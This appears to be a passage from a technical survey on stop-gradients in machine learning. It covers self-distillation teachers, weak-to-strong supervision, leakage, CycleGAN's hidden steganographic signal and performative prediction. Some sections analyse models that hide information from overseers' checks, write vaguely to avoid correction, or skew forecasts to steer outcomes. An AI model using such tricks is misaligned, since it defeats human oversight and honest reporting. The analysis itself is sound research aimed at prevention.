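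Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. When the teacher received only the article, without the answer to the question, the score was 75%. The method works better with larger models because the teacher has to be able to use the extra information it is given. On science questions, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters but seven points better at 14 billion.

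### How fast the teacher should change

Hübotter and colleagues compared four choices for how to update the teacher with the stop-gradient in place, running each three times on the programming problems. The table gives the best and average accuracy during the first 90 training steps.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen initial weights | 48.8% | 44.4% |
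| Moving average | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Blend of initial and current teachers | 50.6% | 45.6% |

Training with the current weights eventually diverged. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same instability, and they attribute it to the loop between student and teacher amplifying small random changes in token probabilities. They also found that a frozen teacher was stable but did worse than a moving-average teacher, because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned.

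The model with b and c suggests why the blend is stable. Hübotter and colleagues combine 99% of the initial teacher's log-probabilities with 1% of the current teacher's. In this model, the student then settles at a probability of about 0.903, just above the initial teacher's 0.9. With a moving average, the student never settles, because the teacher always ends up 3.04 ahead again, so the averaging only slows the rise in confidence.

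*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a failure that fits this pattern. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at each update shortened the answers and lowered accuracy more than a frozen teacher did. The paper explains that a confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then trains a still more confident student. Hübotter and colleagues also found shorter answers, but accuracy on their science questions rose. They used a rate of 1%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Answers can get shorter because the model has stopped repeating itself or because it has stopped checking its work.

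### A teacher with more computation

The help can also be extra computation. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, train a looped language model, which passes its internal state through the same layers four times before producing a token. The student and teacher receive the same text, but the student predicts after the second pass and the teacher after the fourth.

With a frozen teacher, the average score on three years of AIME problems rose from 55.49% to 59.37%. With a teacher that used the current weights and a stop-gradient, it rose to 62.36%. Refreshing the teacher at every step helped here, although it caused divergence in the feedback experiments. This may be because two extra passes add less as the student improves, whereas a worked solution keeps adding information that the student lacks. That explanation is a conjecture, since Wang and colleagues didn't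 compare the two kinds of help in this way.

Training only the student also changes the teacher, because all the passes share weights. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough update improves both if its direction lowers both the student's and the teacher's errors on the task. Under their formula, an update can also improve the student but make the teacher worse.

### What the student can learn from the help

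The student can't fully match a teacher whose input includes information that the student's doesn't. Suppose a problem has two good worked solutions, one beginning with algebra and the other with a diagram. The teacher receives one of them at random and gives its opening a probability of 0.9. The student's input doesn't show which solution the teacher received, so its best prediction is 0.5 for each opening. This leaves a KL divergence of 0.37 nats between the teacher's prediction and the student's.

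Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that, in general, the loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence between the average teacher and the student. The second is the mutual information between the help and the next token, which measures how much the help changes the teacher's predictions. The student can't reduce the second term, but a trainable teacher could by ignoring the solution. The full gradient's bias in A-split has the same cause.

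In experiments by Yang and colleagues on a model that reasons about images and text, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then returned to about its starting level. They attribute this to the part of each gradient that depends on the particular solution. These parts cancel on average, so they can explain the results only if their effects build up over the course of training. The teacher shares the student's current weights in this setup, so the model's growing confidence may also have contributed.

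Their own method checks the answer to determine whether each token should become more or less likely, and uses the teacher only to determine by how much. It raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.69 points over the starting model and kept improving after ordinary self-distillation had begun to decline.

A teacher that always answers correctly can still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which an answer is correct if all its bits are identical, and the student chooses each bit at random. With ten bits, the student succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is shown the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats it throughout, so it always succeeds when it writes its own answer. However, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given everything the student has written before it. Averaged over the two possibilities, the teacher therefore assigns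 each bit value a probability of one half, as the student already does, so training changes nothing.

Part of the improvement that Zhao and colleagues found with self-distillation may come from a difference in reasoning style between the teacher and the student, rather than from the help given to the teacher. Their teacher used the model's thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning, while the student wrote its training answers without it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used the same mode for the student, the teacher and the final test, and found no lasting gain over the starting model.

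*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher a solution that agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts, so training needs no correct answers from outside. On competition maths, this raised accuracy by 10.5 points to 76.5%, compared with 76.9% for a solution checked against the true answer. A solution to the wrong problem still gave 69.9%, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on relevant content. A model's attempts can also agree on a wrong answer, and on graduate-level science questions the majority solution gave 54.6%, compared with 62.5% for the checked one.

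### Teachers that learn from rewards

A designer can train the teacher safely if something other than agreement determines what it learns. In the example with free numbers, adding ½(1 − q)² to the loss pulls the teacher toward the right answer. Both numbers then stop moving only at p = q = 1, even with the full gradient.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) follows this approach in a model whose teacher and student share all their weights. The teacher earns rewards for successful answers and must stay close enough to the student for the student to learn from it. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) similarly trains the teacher on the results of its own attempts. The paper's proof covers the student's update when the teacher is ideal and the policy is fixed. It does not cover the combined update of shared weights, so the support for joint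 training comes from the rewards and from experiments.

### Sampled text as an accidental gradient block

A model that revises its answers in writing has a partial stop-gradient even if nobody added one. The model generates text by sampling one token at a time from its probabilities. A tiny change in the weights changes the probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to another, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the sampling step. If a model revises a draft and is then trained to write the revision immediately, the revision acts as fixed data during that training step.

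On-policy self-distillation still needs an explicit stop-gradient because its target is the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The answer is fixed text, but those probabilities depend smoothly on the weights, so gradients can flow through them. A method that passes internal states between steps instead of text also loses the block on gradients that text provides by accident.

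Training on the teacher's written answers avoids this problem, but it has usually produced smaller gains. Hübotter and colleagues got 42.7% on the programming problems by fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers, and 48.8% by training on the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, fine-tuning on the majority solution gained 1.4 points, compared with 10.5 from training on probabilities. Both comparisons change the kind of target and whose text the model trains on, so they don't measure the value of probabilities alone.

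Gradients don't pass through the generated text, but training can still favour answers that draw no revision in two ways. First, the same weights write both the draft and the revision, so training the model to draft better can also change how it revises. Second, reinforcement learning can reward a choice of words without differentiating through it. If it rewards agreement between draft and revision, a model can earn the reward by leaving a wrong draft unchanged or by writing something too vague to correct. Rewarding a correct final answer avoids this flaw.

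Self-distillation creates a similar incentive if its gradient includes the effect of early words on later disagreement with the teacher. Suppose a specific opening leads to a later divergence of 1.0 from the teacher, and a vague one leads to 0.1. If the model chooses the specific opening with probability u, the expected divergence is 0.1 + 0.9u, which is lowest at u = 0. A gradient that includes this effect therefore pushes the model away from the specific opening, while the usual gradient does not, because it treats the opening as fixed.

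Hübotter et al. and Shenfeld et al. both tried gradients that include this effect and found no measurable benefit. The mathematics implies a danger that the answers become harder to revise, but neither result establishes whether they did.

The teacher's input can also reduce revision. Hübotter and colleagues tested a teacher that received the student's original attempt along with the program output and a successful solution. When this teacher wrote its own program, the result matched the output of the original attempt in 30% of cases, up from 10%. Students trained with this teacher reached 44.5% instead of 48.3%, and their choice of words became less varied. The attempt influenced the teacher through the forward pass, which a stop-gradient doesn't affect.

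### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, an earlier way for a model to learn from its own improved answers. It was meant for training models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method builds answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones, without an external reward. They tested it on algorithmic problems.

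*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version based on imitation. A person answers a question with access to a model M, and this combination is called Amp(M). M then learns to imitate Amp(M), which gives the person a better assistant for the next round. For example, to find the shortest of eight routes, the person could split them into two groups of four, ask M for the shortest in each group, and compare the two answers. Once M can handle eight routes alone, the person can use it the same way for sixteen.

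Amp(M) is a self-generated target because it changes whenever M does. If a person reads M's answers and writes the final one, no gradient can flow back through that person to M's answers. According to the overview, a person doesn't always have to compute Amp(M). If a network replaced the person and received probabilities instead of text, a programmer would need a stop-gradient to keep M from giving answers that merely make the final one easy to imitate.

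Imitation alone doesn't guarantee truth, even with text. If M says that all routes are equally long and the person believes it, the person's answer will repeat the error, and M can imitate that answer perfectly. The method depends on the person's ability to divide the question and notice errors. The overview therefore also considers having Amp(M) inspect M whenever the target changes.

The self-distillation methods of 2026 share this structure, with feedback or a worked solution in place of the person. But they train on the student's own text and use the teacher's probabilities, so they need an explicit stop-gradient.

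### The weak-to-strong confidence term

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, with some errors. A large model learns from those labels and may copy the errors even though it could do better.

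To counter this, the researchers added a term that trains the large model toward its own guesses. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the large model's probability of yes and w the small model's. The hardened guess h is 1 if f exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

(1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, h)

Suppose f is 0.8, w is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. Training on w alone pulls f down toward 0.3. At α = 0.5, the target is the average of 0.3 and 1, or 0.65, so f falls less. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.825, so f rises.

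Hardening creates a correction for the model to learn from. If the target were the unhardened guess with a stop-gradient, the slope with respect to the log-odds would be f − sg(f), which is zero. Hardening also blocks the gradient through h even without a stop-gradient, because h stays constant until f crosses the threshold. But it treats justified guesses and confident mistakes the same way, so if the true answer in the example is no, the added term makes the model worse.

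*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) explains that the threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch lies above it. On a yes-or-no task, half the hardened labels are therefore yes and half are no, so the model can't satisfy the loss term by always answering yes.

The study measured how much of the performance gap the large model recovered. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines this measure so that 0% means the large model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The large model also copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. In some settings the term made little difference or lowered performance.

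*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later found a much smaller effect, with the term only slightly improving the results of GPT-2 series models on a task about harmless answers. The study gave the term a weight of just 0.2 because small batches make the hardened guesses less reliable. Its models were also far less capable than the strongest ones in OpenAI's study, so they may have had less knowledge of their own to counter the weak labels.

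## Leakage that a stop-gradient does and does not block

Leakage is information about the answer that reaches a predictor through a route the designer meant to block. In forward leakage, the predictor's input already contains the answer. In backward leakage, gradients from the predictor train an earlier part of the model to put the answer into that input.

A stop-gradient on the predictor's input prevents the earlier part of the model from learning what helps the predictor, but it doesn't change the input itself, so the predictor can still use any answer the input already contains. Similarly, a quiz contestant could cheat by reading the host's card, or by listening to a friend in the audience who has learned over many shows which coughs are useful. If the friend never heard the results, the coughs would stop improving, but the contestant could still read the card.

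### Batch normalization as a forward leak

Batch normalization makes the encoding of each image depend on the other images in the batch. Suppose a batch has two values, x₁ and x₂, and normalization only subtracts their average. The first output is then (x₁ − x₂)/2, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is −½. A stop-gradient on the average makes backpropagation treat that derivative as zero, but the output's value still depends on x₂.

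This dependence caused a leak in MoCo, the contrastive method with a queue of earlier encodings. For each crop of a photograph, MoCo has to distinguish the encoding of a second crop of that photograph from the encodings in the queue. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) trained it with batches of 256 photographs split across eight graphics processors, each of which normalized its own 32. The two matching crops were therefore normalized with nearly the same averages, while the encodings in the queue had been normalized with averages from other batches.

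An encoder can make these averages visible in its output. If a group's average for a feature is 3, subtracting it turns a zero into −3 in every image of the group. The model can use the −3 as a signature to find the matching crop, without using what the photograph shows.

When MoCo used ordinary batch normalization, its accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, but a classifier that labels each image by its most similar encodings soon became less accurate. MoCo already had a stop-gradient on the encodings to be matched, but this didn't prevent the leak. The network that computes those encodings is a moving average of the trained one, so it can pick up the batch signature without receiving any gradient.

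Kaiming He and colleagues solved the problem by shuffling the batch before encoding the second crops, so that each crop lands on a random processor, and restoring the order afterwards. A crop's group and its partner's group then share about five of their 32 photographs instead of all 32. Shuffling changes only the grouping, so its success is good evidence that the batch averages were the source of the leak.

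### Did batch normalization keep BYOL from collapsing?

BYOL has no loss term that pushes different images apart, and some researchers suspected that batch normalization did this indirectly. Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht argued this in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020). They trained a small network on STL-10 for ten passes and varied the normalization in the projector and the predictor, the two small networks that follow the encoder. The encoder kept its batch normalization.

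| Normalization in projector and predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization in both | 57.7% |
| Batch normalization in the projector only | 55.3% |
| Batch normalization in the predictor only | 48.0% |
| Layer normalization in both | 29.4% |
| None | 28.3% |
| Random baseline | 28.8% |

Without normalization, the BYOL projector's outputs for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they had collapsed. With batch normalization, the average was 0.88 for two views of the same image and 0.27 for different images. Layer normalization, which uses only the values of one image, didn't help. Imbue concluded that BYOL works by comparing each image with the average of its batch.

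Richemond, Grill and colleagues, some of whom helped develop BYOL, replied in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020) with larger runs of 1,000 passes through ImageNet.

| Version of BYOL | Uses batch statistics in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Yes | 74.3% |
| No normalization | No | 0.1% |
| No normalization, adjusted starting weights | No | 65.7% |
| Group normalization and weight standardization | No | 73.9% |

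For the third version, Richemond and colleagues ran one batch through the network before training, measured the average and spread at each layer, and set the starting scales and offsets to match. They then trained without normalization. The fourth version normalizes the values within each image and the weights within each layer, so it doesn't allow comparisons between images either. They suggest that batch normalization mainly compensates for badly scaled starting weights. These weights do extra harm in BYOL because an untrained network also produces the targets.

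The reply disproves the claim that BYOL needs batch statistics, because two versions learned without them. It doesn't show that batch statistics have no contrastive effect when present. The 0.4-point gap between the best two versions is only a rough measure of any such effect, because the fourth version used a different learning rate, weight decay and averaging rate.

The two groups also got different results with batch normalization in the encoder alone. This arrangement had collapsed in the STL-10 tests, but Richemond and colleagues got 72.1% with it in 300-pass runs. They suggest that the choice of optimizer explains the difference. Training time may matter too, since Imbue found that in longer runs, networks with this arrangement started out collapsed and then gradually separated the images. Fetterman and Albrecht also got BYOL to learn without any batch normalization by changing the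 optimizer or adding weight decay, though accuracy was much lower and depended on careful tuning.

Batch normalization can't replace the stop-gradient in any case, since SimSiam had it and still collapsed without one.

### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks push the outputs to look real. A reconstruction loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, trains G to recover the photograph x from the map F(x). The gradient of this loss also reaches F.

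A map doesn't show the colour of a roof, so G shouldn't be able to recover it. But when Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the model on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map that showed the roof as plain grey. They ran several tests to find out how:

- They amplified the contrast of the generated maps. Areas that looked uniform turned out to contain a fine pattern.
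- They added noise to the maps. Noise of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little, so most of the hidden information was in the finest detail.
- They saved the maps as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, and this destroyed the reconstruction.
- They pasted a tree into a photograph at one of two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees.
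- They took an arbitrary map and used gradient descent to alter it until G produced a photograph of their choice. The altered map looked the same as the original.

The alteration needed in the last test became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which suggests that G was learning to respond to ever fainter signals.

A model with two numbers shows why training has this effect. Let d be a detail that maps leave out, with a variance of one. F adds it to the map at strength e, and G multiplies what it finds by g. The average reconstruction loss is

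½(1 − ge)²

At e = 0.01 and g = 1, the loss has a slope of −0.99 in e and −0.0099 in g, so gradient descent increases both. The networks that check realism keep e small, but the loss can still reach zero at e = 0.01 if g grows to 100. Noise of 0.01 in the map then changes G's output by 1, which is as much as the detail itself varies. This would explain why such weak noise ruined the reconstructions.

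A stop-gradient on the map before it enters G makes the slope for e zero, so F no longer learns to hide the detail. The slope for g is still −0.0099, so G can learn to read a trace that F leaves by accident. The stop-gradient also prevents the reconstruction loss from tying each map to its photograph, so F could draw a realistic map of somewhere else.

Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that F wouldn't need to hide it in the picture. They didn't test a stop-gradient.

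### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as "has a hooked beak", and then uses them to predict a label, such as the species of bird. A person can inspect the concepts and correct mistakes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the encoder, which predicts the concepts, and the head, which predicts the label.

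| Training | What trains the encoder | What the head receives in training |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | label loss plus λ times the concept loss | predicted concepts |
| Sequential | concept loss only | predicted concepts from the finished encoder |
| Independent | concept loss only | true concepts |

Sequential training acts as a stop-gradient between the stages, because errors in the label never change the encoder.

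Joint training lets the encoder pass extra information to the head through the exact values of its concept scores. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as "yes", but the head can learn to predict different labels from them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict the label "male".

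Suppose the true concepts leave two labels equally likely, so the best possible label loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the encoder gives a true "yes" a score of 0.7 for one label and 0.9 for the other, the head can bring the label loss close to zero, while the average concept loss rises from 0 to 0.23. This encoding lowers the total loss for any λ below 3. A larger λ pushes the two scores closer together but doesn't remove the incentive. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 raise the concept loss by 0.006, and a head with large weights can still separate them.

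Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the models either predicted labels less well or began to leak more.

### How researchers measure concept leakage

Accuracy doesn't reveal a code of this kind. Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the labels. When every predicted concept was replaced with its true value, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no label accuracy, but the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points because its head had depended on the code, which the true values don't contain.

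They also defined a score for the extra information that each concept carries about the label:

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true concept and y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the label's total uncertainty. The score was close to zero for models with independent training and yes-or-no concepts. Its correlation with the accuracy lost after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts needed to predict the label.

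A low score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single run of each model.

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested for private codes by combining the encoder of one joint model with the head of another. On CUB, a set of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 concepts, the swap lowered accuracy by only 0.49 points at λ = 1. On artificial images of coloured shapes, they reduced λ to as little as 0.01. The original encoder-head pairs remained nearly perfect, but accuracy after a swap fell to chance.

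The swap test can miss a leak that every encoder develops in the same way, so the CUB result doesn't rule out leakage. The test also suggests a remedy, which is to train one encoder with several heads at once so that its codes have to work with all of them. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined this with a penalty on unreliable concepts and roughly doubled post-swap accuracy in the models that leaked.

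### Why soft scores leak after sequential training

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls strictly sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because it removes the gradient path from the label to the concepts. This prevents backward leakage, but soft scores (probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers) can still carry label information that didn't come from a gradient. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which sequential models leaked about as much as joint ones.

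*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an experiment in which a model decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". With true yes-or-no concepts, the head can determine the answer only for 3s and 4s. Half of the other eight digits are odd, so if all digits are equally common, the head can do no better than chance on those eight, and its overall accuracy can't exceed 60%.

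Soft scores allow more leakage. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the encoder might give the 9 a score of 0.05 for "is a 4" and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the head can learn that 0.05 usually indicates a 9 and therefore an odd number. This works even though the encoder has never been trained on labels, because its scores preserve some of the resemblance between images.

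*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that soft scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. In the digit example, the true concepts leave an average of 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the scores can leak at most 0.8 bits.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes these small differences, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that yes-or-no concepts may leak too. For example, if the encoder often mistakes 9s for 4s, a head trained on its predictions can learn that "is a 4" sometimes means an odd digit. Independent training prevents this because a head trained only on true concepts can't learn to use the encoder's mistakes.

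### When people correct a leaky model

Some designers deliberately let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes models whose head also receives a separate encoding of the image. This side channel raises accuracy when the concepts don't determine the label. A stop-gradient on the concept scores doesn't block the side channel.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) examines a proposal that such leakage is harmless under two conditions. The side channel must contain all the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own score. The paper proves that correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost holds.

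Correcting one of a model's predictions can make its final estimate worse, for example when its errors cancel each other. Suppose a model estimates a flat's rent from its total number of rooms. It predicts three bedrooms and one bathroom, and the flat has two of each. The total of four is right, but correcting only the bedroom count lowers it to three.

A designer can train the model to be accurate after a person has corrected every concept. Verghese and colleagues found that this reduced the harm from full corrections but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial ones, which are more common in practice because few users will check a hundred concepts. Adding a penalty for every correction that raises the error made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, without lowering accuracy.

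### Matching the remedy to the route

A developer can find the source of a leak by adding a stop-gradient on the predictor's input and retraining. If the leak disappears, gradients were producing it. Otherwise, the information is in the forward pass, and the developer has to change the input.

| Remedy | Leak it fits | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | the answer is in a known part of the input | copies of the answer elsewhere in the input |
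| Shuffling | examples processed together share a signature | anything that doesn't depend on the grouping |
| Discretizing | small differences in scores or pixels carry the answer | a code made of whole values |
| Separate training | label errors shape the concepts | soft scores, or errors that the head learns to read |
| Stop-gradient | one part learns to signal to another | whatever the value already contains |

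Masking directly fixes a forward leak, but the designer has to know where the answer is in the input. In Hong's copying test, hiding the current patch would have removed the shortcut. In video, hiding one frame may not be enough if the next frame looks almost the same.

Discretizing can block both routes. It removes small differences from the forward pass. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation can't train the encoder through it. Programmers often restore the slope with the expression ĉ + sg(round(ĉ) − ĉ), which has the rounded value but a slope of one. The stop-gradient in this expression reopens the backward route, so the encoder can learn a code made of wrong yes-or-no answers. Eight such answers have 256 combinations, enough to identify every species in CUB.

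Noise has a similar weakness. Adding a little to CycleGAN's maps would mask the faint signal, but if gradients still reach F, training could strengthen the signal or spread it over larger areas. Combining noise with a stop-gradient would avoid that but lose the link between map and photograph. For concept models, the safest combination in the measurements by Parisini and colleagues was independent training with yes-or-no concepts. Its accuracy is limited by how much information the chosen concepts contain about the label. With some concepts removed, a head that received the true values of the rest reached only 84% accuracy on CUB, compared with 100% for the full set.

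## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

If a ticket site predicts that a concert will sell out, fans may hurry to buy tickets and make the prediction come true. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there. Perdomo and colleagues call both kinds performative.

Ordinary training on observed outcomes acts as if it had a stop-gradient, because backpropagation can't trace how people react to a prediction. Some other training methods do capture these reactions, and they can teach a model to make outcomes easier to predict instead of predicting them better.

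### Fixed points and performative optima

Let f(p) be the probability that an event happens after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it. It is a performative optimum if no other forecast has a lower expected loss, counting each forecast's effect on the event.

Suppose the concert sells out with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The expected squared error is

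L = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A stop-gradient on f(p) makes the second term a constant, so the slope is 2(p − f(p)), or 1.2p − 0.4. Training then settles at p = 1/3, the only fixed point. Without the stop-gradient, the slope is 0.4p, so training lowers the forecast until it reaches zero.

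| Training | Forecast | Chance of selling out | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the stop-gradient | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Full gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The forecast of zero has the lower loss, although the concert still sells out one time in five. That forecast discourages some fans from hurrying, which makes the outcome more predictable, and this reduces the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

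For a more popular concert, with f(p) = 0.45 + 0.4p, the fixed point is 0.75 and the performative optimum is 1, although the concert sells out only 85% of the time when the forecast is 1. In both cases, training with the full gradient leads to an exaggerated forecast because an event is easiest to predict when its probability is close to 0 or 1.

A forecaster can also reach the fixed point by retraining, replacing each forecast with the frequency that followed it. Starting from 0.8, the next forecasts for the first concert are 0.52, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.35, and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount)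 and the data depend weakly enough on the model.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.8, which leads back to 0.2. Small gradient steps with a stop-gradient would settle at 0.5.

### Changing the scoring rule

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper when forecasts don't affect events. The usual training loss of language models is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect events, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

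Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. They prove that every strictly proper rule can reward an inaccurate forecast, even when the forecaster's influence is weak enough to leave only one fixed point, meaning one forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about. If the function f from forecasts to outcome probabilities is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome entirely.

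In the concert example, the logarithmic score leads to a less extreme forecast than squared error does, because the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the concert sells out. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.18, and the concert then sells out 27% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated how large the error can get. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from ½. For the forecast of zero in the concert example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the forecast's actual error.

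One simulation used 948 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.100 from the probabilities that followed it and 0.152 from the fixed point. Random functions can't be used to estimate how strongly real forecasts influence events, but these results show that large errors don't require a carefully constructed example.

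If the event has two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can reduce the error as far as a designer likes, but its penalties become very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when the slope is at most 0.4, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof would penalize a small misreport about 110 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near ½. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained with such a rule might learn to predict well only in the range where mistakes are heavily penalized.

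With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. For yes-or-no events, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but only for particular forms of influence.

### Training methods that reach a fixed point

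Changing the training method avoids these limits. Suppose a model publishes a forecast p that the concert will sell out, observes the outcome y (1 if it sells out, 0 if it doesn't) and takes one gradient step on the squared error. The slope is 2(p − y). At the fixed point, p = 1/3, the slope is −4/3 a third of the time and +2/3 otherwise, so it averages zero and the forecast stays there on average.

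This works because the software differentiates the loss for each outcome before averaging over outcomes. Averaging first would give L, whose gradient includes the forecast's effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that training with a stop-gradient converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the forecast's influence there is weak enough.

Treutlein and Hudson explain the difference using a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the forecast p to match the other's belief q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If both choose at the same time, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the first part commits to a forecast and anticipates the second's response, it chooses the performative optimum.

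No-regret learning reaches fixed points too. Regret measures how much better a forecaster could have scored on the outcomes that occurred, ignoring that other forecasts would have caused different outcomes. A site that always forecasts zero has an average loss of 0.20. It has regret because a constant forecast of 0.2 would have had an average loss of 0.16 on the same concerts. A site that always forecasts 1/3 has no regret. Treutlein and Hudson prove that average regret goes to zero only if the average prediction error does, although the forecasts may keep moving between several fixed points.

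Prediction markets come close to a fixed point if no trader has much influence. Suppose a market publishes the average of its traders' forecasts and scores each trader by squared error. In the concert example, a single trader would forecast 0, two equal traders would each forecast 0.25, and ten would each forecast 0.32. A trader with a small share of the market gains little by moving the outcome and does better by predicting it. A large trader can still distort the published average, in which case the small traders' forecasts are more accurate than the average.

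### Methods that restore the incentive

Policy gradients lead to the performative optimum. If the ticket site sometimes forecasts 1/3 and sometimes 0, its average loss is 0.222 for the first forecast and 0.200 for the second, so training shifts toward 0. No gradient passes through the fans' decisions, but the losses already include the effect of those decisions.

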